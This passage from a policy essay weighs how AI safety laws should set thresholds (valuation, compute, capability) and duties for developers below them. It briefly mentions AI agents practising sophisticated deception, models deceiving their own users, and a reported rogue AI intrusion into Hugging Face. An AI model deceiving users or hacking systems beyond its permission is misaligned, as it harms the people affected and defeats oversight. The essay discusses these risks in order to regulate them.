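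A spending trigger would solve most of this. Another option is to use a company's valuation or the capital it has raised. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, includes a valuation above $10 billion and more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI among its measures of scale. Both measures work for a laboratory that has investors but no customers. Companies often announce large funding rounds, so outsiders can check these figures more easily than research spending. The initiative would also cover a company only if its systems exceed a capability threshold set by a new state commission, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature. That would exempt a rich company with a mediocre model, but the commission would need a way to test models that nobody outside the company can use.

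### What could reach developers below the line

Supporters of size thresholds can reply that new dangers appear first at the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful systems to keep posing distinctive risks, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents, even after other dangerous capabilities have spread. The incidents of 2026 fit this view. If large developers report what they find, governments get some warning of what smaller developers' models will later be able to do.

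The length of that warning is uncertain. On the sixfold estimate, a capability takes 1.3 years to move from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which is enough time to pass a law or fix a good deal of software. But R1 followed o1 in four months. The second developer to reach a capability may also be more dangerous than the first if it releases its model's weights, because it then cannot monitor users or cut off their access, as a large laboratory can with its customers.

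A warning also has to reach the government. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face below SB 53's reporting threshold. California learned about it anyway, but not because the law required a report. With biological models, large developers may not even come first, since a non-profit can build a leading one.

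A light duty for every developer would not depend on the order in which capabilities spread. California's November 2026 recommendations, which the Governor of California announced under the heading of baseline standards for "all AI developers", go in this direction. The cost depends on how light the duty is and how many developers owe it. Suppose 5,000 small developers each spend $1,000 a year on a short form, for a total of $5 million. If the forms lead the state to one dangerous model, and the harm prevented is worth $2.5 million as in the earlier example, the duty costs twice what it saves. If only the 200 developers with models above 10^24 FLOP have to file, the total falls to $200,000 and the duty is clearly worthwhile. (All of these numbers are invented.)

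So even a light duty needs a threshold, though it can be very low. Ruiloba Portilla describes an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would require developers to declare any training run above 10^22 FLOP. At 2024 prices, such a run costs about $7,000, which a student project could afford. A disclosure law with that threshold would produce many disclosures about harmless models.

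The main weakness of a short form is that a developer can report only what it knows. One that has never tested its model for dangerous capabilities will have nothing to report about them, so the form should ask whether the developer has run such tests. Answering "no" honestly takes no effort, and the state can use that answer to decide which models to test. Anonymous developers and those that intend harm will ignore the form, and a foreign developer that publishes weights online may do the same.

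Authorities could instead designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can. This spares developers of harmless models entirely, but the Commission has to find the dangerous models first. Caputo suspects that regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to watch, and expects that to stop working if many more companies can produce frontier models. American states would need to build expertise before copying the EU's approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

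Designation suits open-weight models better than secret ones, because a regulator can download and test an open model without asking anyone. By then, however, other people will have downloaded it too. Designation could still make the developer disclose what it knows and assess its next model more carefully, but it couldn't recall the copies. If a laboratory keeps its models in-house, the regulator could act early but may not know there is anything to test. Whistleblowers would help, as would a duty to declare large training runs, though that duty would reintroduce a compute threshold.

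Other laws cover some of the remaining harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that identity fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material are already illegal, whoever developed the tools. These laws work reasonably well when the police can find the offender and the damage is limited, but punishment comes too late for an attack that kills thousands of people. They also work badly when a model deceives its own users, who can't be expected to detect a fault that arose in training.

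Governments could go further and restrict who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is conceivable if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they warn of serious risks to personal liberty and doubt that it would work without close international coordination. They also consider a second set of rules for companies behind the frontier, which could work while only a manageable number of those companies had dangerous models. They think the number is unlikely to stay manageable, and they concede that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the many risky systems behind the frontier.

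They recommend with more confidence heavy public investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence. The great advantage of this approach is that it works against models that no regulator has found. A hospital with well-maintained software is safer from attack whether the attacker uses a model from Anthropic, DeepSeek or an unknown laboratory.

However, defences take different amounts of time to build. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days of learning about it, though its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Defenders need earlier warning of what models can do when defences take longer to build, so exempting small developers is riskiest for biological models.
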